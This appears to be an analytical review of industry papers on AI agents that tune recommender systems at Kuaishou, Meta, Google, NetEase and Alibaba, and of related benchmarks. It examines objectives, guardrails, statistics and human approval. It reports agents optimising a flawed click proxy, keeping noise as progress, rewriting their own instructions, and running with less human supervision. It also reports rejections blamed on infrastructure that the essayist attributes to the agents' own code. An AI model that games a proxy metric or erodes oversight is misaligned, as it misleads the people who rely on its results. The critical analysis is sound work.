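D is a base score oriented towards duration, so the ranking now starts from how long people are likely to watch. The weight β(u) varies with how active the user is, though Lao and colleagues don't say in which direction. A video gets a boost only if its PCV exceeds the threshold τ. These are the results for both versions:

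| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| User watch time | +0.021% | +0.071% |
| Watch time per capita | +0.034% | not reported |
| Real-show | not reported | +0.118% |
| Active devices | −0.023% | not reported |
| Average use per device, ages 18–30 | −0.032% | not reported |
| Diversity (number of interests, novelty, surprise) | small falls | not reported |
| User-experience guardrails | not reported | "stable", without figures |

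Every measure that fell in the first test is missing from the results of the second. Some may be among the guardrails that Lao and colleagues report as stable but don't name. The falls may also have been noise, since they were about as small as the gains. But a formula that favours duration could easily narrow what people see, and the evaluation agent had flagged the falls as risks and used them to justify a redesign. The obvious next step was to check those measures again.

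The threshold is also an odd way to deal with bait. It removes weak signals, which may be useful, but bait was a problem because its PCV can be high. Lao and colleagues call the threshold a quality gate, though it tests only whether PCV is high, not whether the video is good. Suppose a misleading clip has a PCV of 0.8, a good recipe video has 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3. The first formula boosts the clip twice as much as the recipe video, and the second boosts it five times as much, because subtracting the threshold leaves 0.5 and 0.1.

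It's also unclear whether PCV contributed anything to the second result, because the agents changed the base score, the weight and the threshold together. Ranking by duration would probably raise watch time even with β set to zero. Lao and colleagues report no test of the new base score alone. The evaluation agent still stored the lesson that PCV becomes more reliable with all three changes, and future agents can use that lesson.

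AgentX applies a stricter standard when it changes a model's structure, and the same standard would have helped in the PCV case. In one experiment, the agents added a gate from a research paper, and the model's offline score rose by 0.0003. The training logs showed that the gate's output had stayed close to zero, so the gate could hardly have caused the gain, and the system did not record it. After a one-line fix, the score rose by 0.0022 and the logs confirmed that the gate was working.

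The redesign also changed PCV's purpose. PCV was supposed to capture value that watch time misses, but after one round of feedback it had become an adjustment to a duration score, and the team accepted it because watch time went up. This could happen without anyone intending it, because an evaluation agent whose primary objective is watch time will tend to keep whatever part of a new signal aligns with watch time.

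### Guardrails that a large gain can outweigh

Lao and colleagues call their procedure a "guardrail veto", but their rules are looser than the name suggests. An experiment is judged mainly on the guardrails of its own business area, plus a few that apply across the company. Within an area, the system combines several business objectives into a composite lifetime-value score and uses the overall result, so a fall in one metric doesn't automatically block a change. Severe deterioration does block it, while moderate deterioration sends it to exception review, where it can go ahead if the gain is large enough.

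They say they do this to limit "false negatives", meaning good changes that a noisy guardrail blocks because of a false alarm. This is a real problem. If a team watched 20 independent metrics and rejected any change with a statistically significant fall in one of them, it would reject about 40% of harmless changes by chance alone.

The objection to a composite score is that gains can offset harm. Suppose a change raises watch time by 0.5% and complaints by 2%. If the composite gives watch time five times the weight of complaints, the change scores 5 × 0.5 − 2 = +0.5 and looks good. With three times the weight, it scores 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 and looks bad. Lao and colleagues publish neither the weights nor the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how much harm a given gain can offset.

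Lifetime value usually means what a user is worth to a company for as long as they stay. If Kuaishou uses the term this way, a harm lowers the score only if it makes people leave or become less profitable. For example, if someone loses sleep to the app but keeps coming back, the lost sleep wouldn't lower the score.

A composite has one advantage over strict limits, which is that it can catch five small declines that would each pass a limit on their own. A company could use both, with a composite for ordinary business metrics and fixed limits for the few harms it refuses to trade for gains elsewhere.

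Kuaishou's rules may not be entirely consistent. Under the monitoring agent's instructions, when an experiment runs on both versions of the app, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Nebula, a guardrail violation on either one blocks a keep decision. This is stricter than the exception policy, unless the people who review exceptions can overrule the agent.

A second Kuaishou system shows the trade in explicit form. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe an agent that tunes recommendations for shopping. They call guardrails hard constraints when the agent selects a strategy for testing. Once test results arrive, however, the agent compares versions by a formula in which guardrails are only a penalty:

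utility = weighted gains in core metrics − λ × weighted falls in guardrail metrics

In one of the five versions tested, sales rose by 2.566%, but all four guardrail metrics fell, by a total of 1.37 percentage points. Its utility would be about +1.2 if every weight and λ were set to 1 and there were no discount for uncertainty. The real formula discounts each result according to its uncertainty, which reduces the penalty for a possible harm that the test was too small to confirm.

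Jiang and colleagues report every guardrail with a confidence interval, which makes their claims much easier to check than those for AgentX. Their final version raised sales by 4.829% "while maintaining positive gains across all guardrail metrics". The four guardrail estimates are all positive, but their intervals all include zero, so the test found no clear benefit or harm on any of them. Watch time, for example, changed by +0.078%, with an interval from −0.08% to +0.23%.

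The four guardrails are live-stream sales, platform-wide sales, platform-wide orders and watch time, which is the objective in the main feed. They protect Kuaishou's other businesses from the shopping team's changes, and none directly measures harm to users.

### How the agents revise their own instructions

AgentX also rewrites its agents' instructions, using a method that Lao and colleagues call Semantic-Gradient-based Prompt Optimization (SGPO). The "gradient" is a written diagnosis, such as a note that the brainstorming agent keeps proposing ideas without citing evidence. The name comes from neural network training, where a gradient indicates how to change each number to reduce the error.

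A language model reads records of past sessions and writes the diagnosis, and a second agent turns it into an edit to the agent's instructions. AgentX then runs the old and new instructions on the same set of tasks. An evaluator scores both outputs, and the new instructions replace the old ones only if they score higher by a set margin and pass a safety check. The safety check requires the new version to respect the limits on tools and keep the human reviews, which matters because the edit may alter the agent's validation rules.

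Over five rounds, the brainstorming agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. The largest jump came when the new instructions required every idea to follow a standard outline: the problem, how the idea would help the business, the formula, where the code would go, what to check and what could go wrong. These edits probably made proposals clearer, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each round generates new tasks and new scoring criteria. The evaluator also scores only the written proposal, and a well-organised proposal can still fail with users.

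The team could test the coding agent better, using code changes that engineers had already written and merged. It gave the agent only the requirements and graded the result against the engineers' code. On one complex module, the agent's score rose from 2.6 to 4.9 out of 5 as its instructions accumulated lessons from earlier failures. In another case, an edit based on a wrong diagnosis cut the score from 3.67 to 1.80, and the comparison step rejected it.

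According to the paper's conclusion, AgentX also updates its underlying language model, but the method as described leaves the model fixed and edits one agent's instructions at a time, which makes the system's "self-evolution" fairly modest.

### Ten launches from 374 ideas

In three weeks, three AgentX "workers", each running the whole loop, produced the following results:

| | Main feed | Life services | Total |
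|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Passed review | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Coded and tested on live users | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Fit to launch | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Lao and colleagues give no confidence interval for the total gain of 0.561% in app time, and two or three of the hundred tests could have succeeded by chance. They also report no test of the eight main-feed changes together, so the total is valid only if the separate gains add up. Three weeks was too short to reveal slow effects.

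In its third-quarter results, Kuaishou (2026) reported that average daily time per user had fallen from a year earlier, and blamed competition. A company's A/B tests can keep showing gains during such a decline, because competitors draw users away from both groups in a test. The agents may well have made the decline smaller. The decline also helps explain why the company wants more time from each user.

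Lao and colleagues compare each AgentX worker with an engineer working by hand:

| Per worker | AgentX | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Results fit to launch, per week | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time, per week | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that prove fit to launch | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The agents produce about 14 times as many launchable results as an engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time. The average gain per result is therefore much smaller, at about 0.06% for the agents compared with 0.21% for an engineer. Excluding the two life-service results raises the agents' average to 0.07%. YouTube's agents also produced many small gains.

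An engineer's idea is also nearly twice as likely to succeed. Lao and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that engineers discard their weak ideas before anyone counts them. If the count for AgentX starts with the 106 ideas that passed review, its success rate is 9.4%, well above the engineers' 5.1%. That comparison is too generous to the agents, because people helped choose those 106. Either way, the table leaves out the time people spent reviewing the agents' work, and Lao and colleagues don't say how many engineers were in the comparison or what period it covered.

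From the first week to the third, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, and launchable results rose from two to five. Lao and colleagues conclude that self-revision helped the system produce "more of the right ideas". The total did rise, but the number of launchable results per hundred running experiments fell from about 13 to about 8. The share of ideas that passed review, however, tripled from 15% to 45%. Better proposals could explain that increase, but so could reviewers becoming more lenient or more confident in the system, and the trial had no comparison group to separate these explanations.

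### Whose failures they were

Lao and colleagues attribute 91.4% of the 268 rejections to Kuaishou's platform and infrastructure and only 8.7% to the agents. The table below compares their attribution with what AgentX's design requires of the brainstorming agent.

| Reason for rejection | Share | Blamed on | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another experiment already holds the setting | 64.7% | Platform | Scan past experiments for conflicts |
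| Data about the user or video is unavailable | 14.5% | Infrastructure | Check that the data exists; mark unknowns |
| Breaks a fixed rule or limit | 7.5% | Agent | Stay within documented capabilities |
| A required switch is off | 6.4% | Platform | No specific instruction |
| Repeats an earlier experiment | 5.2% | Platform | Avoid ideas already rejected or passed |
| Weak hypothesis or likely harm to a guardrail | 1.2% | Agent | Tie every idea to the main objective |
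| Impossible to implement | 0.6% | Platform | Don't invent parameter names |

If an agent receives a library of old experiments and still repeats one, it has made a mistake, whatever the platform is like. Blame for conflicts over settings is harder to assign. The agent has instructions to look for these conflicts, but apparently only the later validation agent has a tool for checking a setting on the testing platform. Lao and colleagues sensibly propose running such a check before brainstorming begins.

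The figure for weak hypotheses is also a minimum. Each rejected idea goes into only one category, in an order of priority that puts conflicts first and weak hypotheses near the end. An idea that was both weak and in conflict therefore counts only as a conflict, and the table doesn't show how many such ideas there were.

The argument is weaker still for coding, where Lao and colleagues attribute more than 95% of failures to infrastructure. Of the failures, 35% are errors in wiring up the test version of the code, 20% are violations of compiler rules and 15% are badly structured if/else branches, all in code the agent wrote. Elsewhere in the paper, the team's quality score deducts points from the agent for syntax errors and for breaking the codebase's conventions, and the coding agent's instructions list "debug-wiring defect" and "infra" as different causes of failure. By those standards, the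 agent is responsible for at least 70% of the coding failures. It is clearly not responsible only for the 10% in which the local test environment was unavailable.

These errors wouldn't be failures of infrastructure even if better templates could prevent them. Lao and colleagues may mean that they are errors of convention rather than of reasoning, which is plausible and useful for anyone improving the system.

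Both breakdowns also omit the 90 ideas that reached live users and didn't prove fit to launch. Of the 364 ideas that failed, reviewers rejected 268, six were lost between approval and launch, and 90 failed after testing. Most of engineers' A/B tests fail too, so these results don't suggest that the agents are unusually bad. But when a sound, well-coded idea doesn't improve the feed, the idea itself has failed, and these are the only failures that users experienced.

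About 173 of the 364 failures were conflicts over settings, so the overall claim depends mostly on who should be held responsible for them. The conflicts also undermine a separate claim, that output will grow almost in proportion to the number of workers because ideas don't compete for a shared resource. Nearly two thirds of the rejected ideas lost such a competition, and adding workers would presumably increase it.

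### The successor system

The June paper includes a separate study of agents that change the ranking models. The agents ran 214 experiments combining modules from research papers. Of these, 180 finished, and 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's model on public data. Twenty-two went to live tests, where five did well and two were fit to launch. Together, those two raised live-stream viewing time by 0.865%. Better results on past data were a poor predictor of success with users.

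Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, report on about 25 days of observing the next version. In 560 of 636 completed experiments (88%), the new model had a higher AUC than the one in use. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a video someone clicked, above a randomly chosen negative one. This measure of success is lenient, because each experiment can go through several rounds with only the best one counted, and any improvement counts, however small.

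Building on earlier experiments rarely produced a new best result. In the longest-running setting, 7 of 77 attempts to refine an earlier result beat every previous result in the same line of work, as did 5 of 120 attempts to combine results. Live tests in five business settings still showed substantial gains, including a 0.3% to 0.8% increase in watch time from a model that needed about 10% less computation. That model alone may have added as much viewing as the eight main-feed changes from June.

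The agents in the new version have less control over the target than YouTube's reward persona does. They can redesign the network and sometimes the training loss, but they can't redefine what the model predicts. Yang and colleagues also require a person to approve any change to the agents' tools or instructions before it takes effect, and people still control the deployment of new models.

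## Meta and other companies: what each system is told to maximise

At Kuaishou, people still deploy new models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given one of its agents more freedom. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the settings of a live recommender every three days and applies the changes itself. CORAL (Constraint-Optimized Recommender via an Agentic Loop) adjusts numerical settings, such as how many candidate videos each retrieval source may supply, but doesn't write ranking code. Engineers used to set these numbers by hand and seldom revisited them.

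### CORAL's objective and its budget

In slightly simplified notation, the best settings in cycle t are

s\*(t) = the s that maximises J(s, t), subject to c(s, t) ≤ B

Here, s is the full list of settings, J is the business objective, c is the cost of running the recommender, and B is a fixed budget. Azhar and colleagues take J to be engagement. J and c depend on time t because users, content and other models keep changing, so last month's best settings may no longer be the best. The agent's task is to minimise the total gap, over many cycles, between J at the best settings and J at the settings it chooses.

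The constraint protects Meta's computing budget, but the formula has no safeguard for users against changes that raise engagement but harm them. CORAL does have automated guardrails. The team lists feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change and "safety constraints", but doesn't define the safety constraints.

Whoever runs the system chooses both the objective and the constraint, and the method would work with other objectives and constraints. They could in principle replace watch time with a survey measure of regret. In practice, the loop is better suited to measures that respond within three days. A regret survey would need tens of thousands of answers every cycle, while watch time is already in the logs.

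### One three-day cycle

CORAL runs the same steps in the same order each time:

1. An analysis tool summarises the engagement and cost of each part of the system, and how they have changed.
2. A retrieval tool fetches the relevant history from memory. The memory holds past statistics, the language model's own written assessments, and past settings with their measured results.
3. An attribution tool estimates the effect of the previous change.
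4. The language model proposes an adjustment for each part, within fixed limits, and gives a reason and a level of confidence.
5. An optimiser checks the proposal against the budget and, if it costs too much, replaces it with the closest affordable one.
6. Another tool applies the settings to the live recommender, where they stay until the next cycle.

Mathematicians call step 5 a projection. Suppose three retrieval sources share a budget of 100 candidates and the language model proposes 50, 40 and 30, or 120 in total. If every candidate uses the same share of the budget and "closest" means geometrically closest, the projection subtracts about 6.7 from each source and returns 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3. CORAL therefore can't exceed the budget, whatever the language model writes. This guarantee is possible because software can calculate budget use before anything goes live, which it can't do for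 complaints or regret.

The memory covers three cycles, or nine days. Azhar and colleagues want to exclude old results that no longer apply, and they describe the three-day cycle and the three-cycle memory as sensible defaults that they didn't tune. With a nine-day memory, the agent can't learn from an effect that takes two weeks to appear. Three-day windows are also risky when the agent compares the days before a change with the days after it, because Monday to Wednesday differs from Thursday to Saturday even when the settings stay the same. An A/B test solves this problem, and the agent uses one where it is available.

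### CORAL's two deployments

CORAL was first deployed on a video service that gathers candidates from several retrieval sources. It moved budget from sources whose videos people rarely watched to those that produced more engaged views.

Meta ran an A/B test in each of three rounds. The agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time but had no significant effect on sessions, which are visits to the app with at least one video view. Its second proposal overcorrected by shifting the budget more aggressively, and had no significant effect on any metric. After several more cycles, the agent reached the version that Meta deployed, which raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. Since the two gains are nearly equal, the average session stayed about as long as before.

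Azhar and colleagues conclude that the agent's decisions improve as the loop repeats. Three rounds with a setback in the middle are weak evidence for that, because a random search that kept its best result would also tend to finish above where it started. Comparing the agent with and without its memory would settle the question. YouTube's team ran a comparison of this kind, but Azhar and colleagues don't report one.

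They then let the agent choose separate budgets for different groups of users. For new users the service knew little about, the agent favoured sources that rely on a video's content and the current context over those that need a long history. Sessions in this group rose by 0.23%. This is probably the paper's best case that users benefit, since settings tuned to heavy users are likely to serve newcomers badly. However, the extra sessions may again reflect only a stronger habit.

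In the second deployment, on another service, CORAL instead had to cut costs while holding engagement steady. It chose how much computing power to spend on each group of users. The first round saved millions of dollars a year, and the second extended the change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%. Engagement was "statistically unchanged", but without a confidence interval it's hard to know how large a fall the test could have missed. Every site-wide gain from YouTube's agents was below 0.1%, so a test that can't detect a 0.1% loss could miss one larger than any of those gains.

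The agent also allocates computing power where it yields the most engagement. People who would use the service equally often with either recommender therefore get the one that uses less computing power. Their recommendations may get worse without affecting J.

The language model cost only tens of dollars for each deployment, so cost is no reason to run the loop less often. A person tracks what CORAL does, but the loop doesn't wait for approval. Azhar and colleagues suggest extending CORAL to the retrieval and ranking logic itself, and they expect automated guardrails to gradually replace human supervision "as confidence in the agent grows". That confidence would presumably come from a run of good A/B results on sessions, watch time and cost, which can't show that it is safe to remove a person whose job includes noticing other problems.

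### More accurate predictions

Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent, or REA, in March 2026. REA improves the models that rank advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It draws ideas from a database of past experiments and from a separate research agent. It tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of its computing budget on the best candidates. Training a model can take days, so REA shuts down until the job finishes. Engineers confirm the plan and the budget beforehand and give final approval.

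Meta reports that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models, but does not define the accuracy measure or the baseline. A literal doubling is hard to believe in such a mature system. *MLE Agents*, also from Meta, reports that more than a thousand experiments on a search model reduced its prediction error by about 3.4%. Perhaps Meta means that REA's improvements were twice as large as those from other methods.

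Meta's second claim is that three engineers using REA prepared launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. Meta doesn't report how many of these proposals it launched.

Greater accuracy means the models better predict how people respond to ads. Meta says this "translates directly to stronger advertiser outcomes and better experiences", but the announcement includes no A/B test results for advertisers or users.

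The other Meta team did run an A/B test. Its agents improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before they type anything. They try to minimise

0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting what people do after the click

Engineers chose these weights because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of later behaviour had matched live results more closely than better predictions of clicks.

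The first version of the agents optimised only a measure of click prediction. When users search for a destination they already have in mind, their clicks are very easy to predict. The measure gave too much credit for predicting these clicks, so higher scores didn't reliably lead to better results with users. Engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the objective. The agents couldn't have done this themselves, because they don't run the live tests and can judge their work only by the score.

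The 0.23% gain in search volume came from a test of about a week, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. The final model also made the page appear more slowly, which worsened a guardrail metric, but the team accepted the delay in return for the gain. The team notes that an agent that optimises only quality won't point out such a trade-off. It's unclear whether more searching is good for users. Someone who finds the right result at once has less reason to search again, and a tempting suggestion can prompt a search the user hadn't planned. The team acknowledges in a checklist attached to the paper that it doesn't discuss risks such as "reward misspecification", which means giving a system the wrong objective.

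### Goals in plain language and in formulas

GEARS, a third Meta system, lets operators state what they want in ordinary language, which *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls "vibe optimization". An operator might ask for more long-term engagement with the guardrails intact, and the agent turns the request into objectives and constraints. It then uses an experiment that tested several versions of a ranking to look for groups of users who should each get a different version.

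In one such experiment, the first version lowered "Metric 1" by 0.049% and raised "Metric 2" by 0.282%, while the second did roughly the opposite. GEARS's solution gave very active users the first version and less active users the second, which raised one metric and kept the other level. Yun and colleagues write that active users "benefit more" from the first version, but their only evidence is that a metric improved. They never name the metrics, so their gains of 0.011% to 0.37% on nine Meta surfaces show little about what changed for users.

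The agent can also misread a request. The team tested it on 100 precise instructions, such as to maximise one metric without lowering another. Its first choice was the best available policy 86% of the time and among the best five 94% of the time. "Long-term engagement" is much vaguer than these instructions, and the agent's interpretation of it becomes the objective.

GEARS looks further ahead than CORAL. It rejects a way of grouping users if too many of them would change groups within six months, and the gains from one policy lasted through a month-long check on past data. But the six-month rule tests whether very active users stay very active, not how six months of a new ranking affects them.

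Google's AgenticRecTune tunes the settings of Discover, the company's content feed. These include scoring weights like the ones X published. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRecTune*, write the goal as

maximise the primary metrics, subject to: each secondary metric ≥ its baseline

Primary metrics include daily active users and engagement. Setting a minimum for each secondary metric is stricter than using a composite score, as Kuaishou does, but how much this protects users depends on which metrics have a minimum.

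One of the agents proposes settings, a second criticises them, and a third prepares A/B tests and collects the results. The system learns from live tests instead of offline scores, which avoids the problem that Meta's search team had with its click measure. But every idea that passes the critic gets its first real test on live users.

### A baseline that can drift

NetEase, a Chinese internet company known for its games, uses an agent called AutoLR on the feeds of its gaming-community app DASHEN. The agent optimises an offline score made from click and watch-time metrics (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, *AutoLR*, 2026). It discards any change that worsens a protected metric by more than a set margin, however large the gain in the score. If a remaining change raises the score enough, the agent adds it to the baseline for later experiments, and it stores changes with smaller gains. Engineers decide which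 candidates get an A/B test, and full release is decided at a meeting called Launch Review.

Nine of these reviews reported gains. In eight of them, the total time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues add these eight figures to get 10.83%, but warn that the sum isn't an estimate of the total effect because the tests covered two different feeds.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw they call the "KEEP ratchet". AutoLR trained each candidate once and compared its score with the baseline. If a change did nothing useful but scored 0.001 higher by luck, the agent would keep it, and it would be recorded as progress. Every later experiment would then build on that change and inherit any harm it did. About 70 of the 1,586 candidates became part of the baseline after a single run, with the check for random variation switched off. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how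 much of the recorded progress was real, and they recommend that an agent repeat a test before it keeps a change.

Meta's search team took more care but may have the same problem. It trained an extra model with each batch to gauge random variation, and kept a candidate only if it beat that model by 0.0005, the average difference between such runs in the past. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one useless change in five would pass by luck. The agents kept 29.6% of their candidates, so a good share of the 325 accepted changes may have done nothing. The final model did improve the live metric in an A/B test, which is much better evidence than the count of accepted changes.

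Zhang and colleagues describe two other systems that limit what a language model may decide. NOVA puts each candidate through a series of checks, from whether the code makes sense to how it affects live users. PILOT leaves statistical decisions and permissions to fixed software. These safeguards can prevent careless launches, but they don't affect the choice of objective.

### Advertising revenue

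*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's international e-commerce group, describes a system intended for "human-free operation". Its agents redesign a model that recommends products, including its loss function, over as many as 50 rounds. The offline score measures how often the product a person went on to choose appears near the top of the model's list. Every five rounds, another agent turns lessons from recent experiments into written rules for the next ones.

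Mu and colleagues tested the result for seven days on the advertising platform of a Southeast Asian shopping company, with 20% of users in each group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85% and the click-through rate by 1.02%. If the number of ads stayed the same, part of the revenue gain came from higher revenue per click, which rose by about 0.8%. They report no guardrail metric and no measure of what happened to shoppers after they clicked.

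### The systems compared

| System | What the agent may edit | Objective | Guardrails | Length of live test | Who approves a launch | Welfare measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Training procedure, network, reward | North star metrics, unnamed | In the prompt, unnamed | Days to weeks | Engineers review the metrics | None |
| Kuaishou AgentX | Ranking formulas and models | Time in the app; revenue in life services | Composite score; exceptions for large gains | Within a three-week trial | A person authorises wider release | None named |
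| Meta CORAL | Retrieval budgets, computing power per user group | Sessions and watch time; or lower cost at steady engagement | Computing budget, limits on each change, undefined "safety constraints" | Not given | Agent applies changes; a person supervises | None |
| Meta REA | Ad-ranking models | Model accuracy, undefined | Computing budget, access controls | No live test reported | Engineers | None |
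| Meta search agents | Network and training settings | Weighted prediction error offline; search volume online | Page speed, which worsened | About a week | Engineers | None |
| Meta GEARS | Which users get which version | Operator's request; metrics unnamed | Unnamed metrics, stability checks | Not given | Not given | None named |
| NetEase AutoLR | Model and configuration code | Click and watch-time score | Strict limits on unnamed metrics | Not given | Engineers, then Launch Review | None |
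| Google AgenticRecTune | Score weights and other settings | Primary metrics such as daily users and engagement | Floors under secondary metrics | — | — | — |
| Alibaba EvoRec | Network, loss and training of an ad model | Prediction offline; revenue and clicks online | None reported | 7 days | Not given | None |

The companies may well measure welfare elsewhere. A different team may run any well-being surveys, and engineers writing papers about design agents for other engineers have little reason to include the results. The gaps in the last column therefore aren't evidence that the agents harmed anyone, but users can't take reassurance from the papers either.

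### Company reports as evidence

An A/B test on millions of people is strong evidence for a narrow claim, such as that CORAL's new settings caused the extra sessions. Few outside researchers could run such a test.

A company also chooses which results to publish, and this selection inflates the reported effects, especially small ones like those in these papers. Suppose a change truly raises watch time by 0.05%, and the test has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The measured increase must reach about 0.098% to count as significant. Only about one test in six would reach that threshold, and each of those would show at least 1.96 times the true effect.

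Readers can allow for the selection of favourable results if they know how many results there were. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed ranking, reports 270 results from six experiments, of which about fourteen would look significant by chance. Lao and colleagues reported that Kuaishou tested 100 ideas on users to get ten launches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such count for AutoLR, and no confidence intervals or full records of how the tests assigned users.

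The GEARS results, like YouTube's, use unnamed metrics, so an outsider learns only that the agent can change a number the company cares about.

Slow effects are the hardest to see in these reports. Where a company gives the length of a live test, it is usually about a week, while new habits typically took 14 weeks to form in the 2022 study. A company could keep a small random group of users on the old ranking for a year and compare them with everyone else, but none of the results above comes from such a comparison.

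Outsiders can't fill these gaps by repeating the work. *AutoRSE* (2026) notes that the YouTube and Kuaishou papers mainly show that agents can do the job inside each company's private system. Nobody outside YouTube, for example, can run its agents with a different objective and see what they build.

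## Benchmarks and simulations of AI systems that optimise a score

Outsiders can still ask language models to improve a recommender, using public data. *AutoRSE*, a benchmark built mainly at the University of Science and Technology of China, does this with six published recommendation models.

### Six models, twelve hours each

Each agent received the code for one model, training data, a GPU and twelve hours. It had no internet access and never saw the test answers. If it stopped early, a supervising program prompted it to continue. The team paired three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) with three harnesses, the software through which a model edits files and runs commands. Seven of the nine pairings were technically possible, and each made three attempts at every task.

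Three tasks involve predicting clicks or similar responses, scored by AUC. The other three involve picking the next item a person will choose, scored by NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. If the person chose one item and the model placed it at position r in its list, then

NDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise

First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The model's score is the average over all users. The gains below are averages over the seven pairings, calculated from the published scores.

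| Model to improve | Data | Metric | Starting score | Average gain | Pairings that beat the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | Amazon beauty products | NDCG@10 | 0.0332 | +63.1% | 6 of 7 |
| HSTU | Amazon beauty products | NDCG@10 | 0.0535 | +27.0% | 7 of 7 |
| IntSR | Amazon Kindle books | NDCG@10 | 0.6940 | −2.6% | 2 of 7 |
| OneTrans | Kuaishou search and video logs | AUC | 0.6767 | +6.2% | 6 of 7 |
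| WuKong | MovieLens film ratings | AUC | 0.9645 | +1.7% | 7 of 7 |
| RankMixer | Criteo ad clicks | AUC | 0.7859 | +1.5% | 7 of 7 |

The team reports an average gain of 16.1%, but the average falls to 6.8% without TIGER. TIGER has no official code, so the team adapted an open-source community version, and the agents may have been fixing a baseline that nobody had tuned properly. A production system that engineers have worked on for years has much less to fix, which is one reason the reported gains from YouTube's agents are hundredths of a percent.

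IntSR has to handle both search and recommendation, and changes that improved one often worsened the other. Five of the seven pairings made IntSR worse. The team suspects that the agents' generic tuning either created conflicts between the two tasks or fitted quirks of the validation data, the examples an agent uses to check its progress.

Opus 4.8 gained 24.4% on average in the Claude Code harness but only 1.4% in Terminus-2, a surprisingly large difference. About 18 of the 23 points between them come from TIGER alone, so this result too may reflect one odd task more than harnesses in general.

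### Tuning or new ideas

*AutoRSE* distinguishes four levels of research capability: execution, engineering optimisation, algorithmic innovation and conceptual innovation. It concludes that current agents have mastered the first two, show a little of the third and are far from the fourth.

The main evidence comes from a language model that sorted the agents' 4,425 experiments by type and classed 91.7% as engineering. These experiments combined several models into an ensemble (59.0% of all experiments), adjusted numerical settings (26.2%) or changed the training procedure (6.6%). The rest tried new input features (4.2%), new network structures (3.1%) or new training objectives (1.0%).

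The team also writes that most of the agents' gains come from engineering, but the count doesn't measure gains. An agent may try fifty sets of ensemble weights for a tiny improvement, because each takes very little effort, while a single new feature produces most of the gain. In one HSTU run, tuning and training changes raised the validation score by 3.4%, and adding product descriptions to the input raised it by 6.6%.

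Language models also rated the novelty of each final solution from 0 to 4. The average was 2.42, and solutions rated as more novel tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.79). Some of that correlation probably reflects differences between the tasks, because TIGER and HSTU had the most room for improvement and also had the highest novelty scores in the one pairing with scores published by task.

In a further experiment to test directly how ideas affect scores, the team gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a library of methods from research papers and winning competition entries. This raised its scores by an average of 14.2% over its ordinary runs. Asking it to brainstorm eight ideas and choose the best raised them by only 0.7%. With the library, it beat every pairing from the main test on four of the six tasks, including those with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

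This is good evidence that a lack of ideas limited DeepSeek more than a lack of coding skill. The team didn't repeat the test with the two other models, and newer ones may well produce better ideas. A lack of ideas is also less of an obstacle for companies that can give their agents a source of them. Kuaishou's agents already read research papers and reviews of past launches.

The benchmark has a more basic limit as evidence about engagement and welfare, because it fixes the score and counts only a better score as success. Unlike YouTube's reward persona, the agents could not choose what to optimise, and no users saw the results. At Kuaishou, few models that looked promising offline went on to succeed with users.

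### A simulated critic

An agent can tell from an accuracy score that a model is bad, but not why. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives the agent a diagnostic tool and complaints from simulated users.

Their score is NDCG@5, which works like NDCG@10 but counts only the top five positions. They hide the last item each person interacted with, mix it with 99 random items the person never interacted with, and have the model rank all 100. Random ordering would score about 0.03. Ranking one real choice against 99 random items is far easier than searching a whole catalogue, which is why scores here reach 0.39 while HSTU started at 0.05 in the other benchmark.

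Each simulated user combines a real person's history with three traits, each set to low, medium or high: how active the person is, how far they follow the crowd and how varied their interests are. A language model plays this person, reads a list of recommendations and writes a critique. One complaint was that the user wanted cheap accessories, not expensive electronics. A second step summarises the problems that the critiques have in common.

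The diagnostic tool checks the recommender's internals, for example whether the model represents all items in nearly the same way, which would make them hard to tell apart. The agent rewrites this tool as it changes the recommender. If simulated users complain of boredom, the agent can add a metric for variety to check whether the recommendations are too similar.

| What the agent sees | NDCG@5, CDs | NDCG@5, electronics |
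|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.3610 | 0.2508 |
| Score and diagnostic tool | 0.3676 | 0.2515 |
| Score and simulated users | 0.3751 | 0.2573 |
| All three, with a tool that adapts | 0.3865 | 0.2600 |

The simulated users seem to help more than the diagnostic tool, but the differences are small. A version without the planning and literature-search step scored 0.3988 on CDs, 0.012 higher than the full system, which makes the 0.014 gain from adding the simulated users hard to interpret.

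The critic's feedback, like the guardrails in the prompt of YouTube's agent, only influences which changes the agent tries. The team defines the best program as the one with the highest accuracy score, regardless of the critic's feedback.

Kim and colleagues measure "user satisfaction" separately, using two other simulators with different users and, in one case, different personality traits. Simulated people look at pages of four items, decide when to stop, and rate the recommender from 1 to 10. For CDs, the full system raised the rating from 4.6 to 5.0 in one simulator and from 4.6 to 4.9 in the other.

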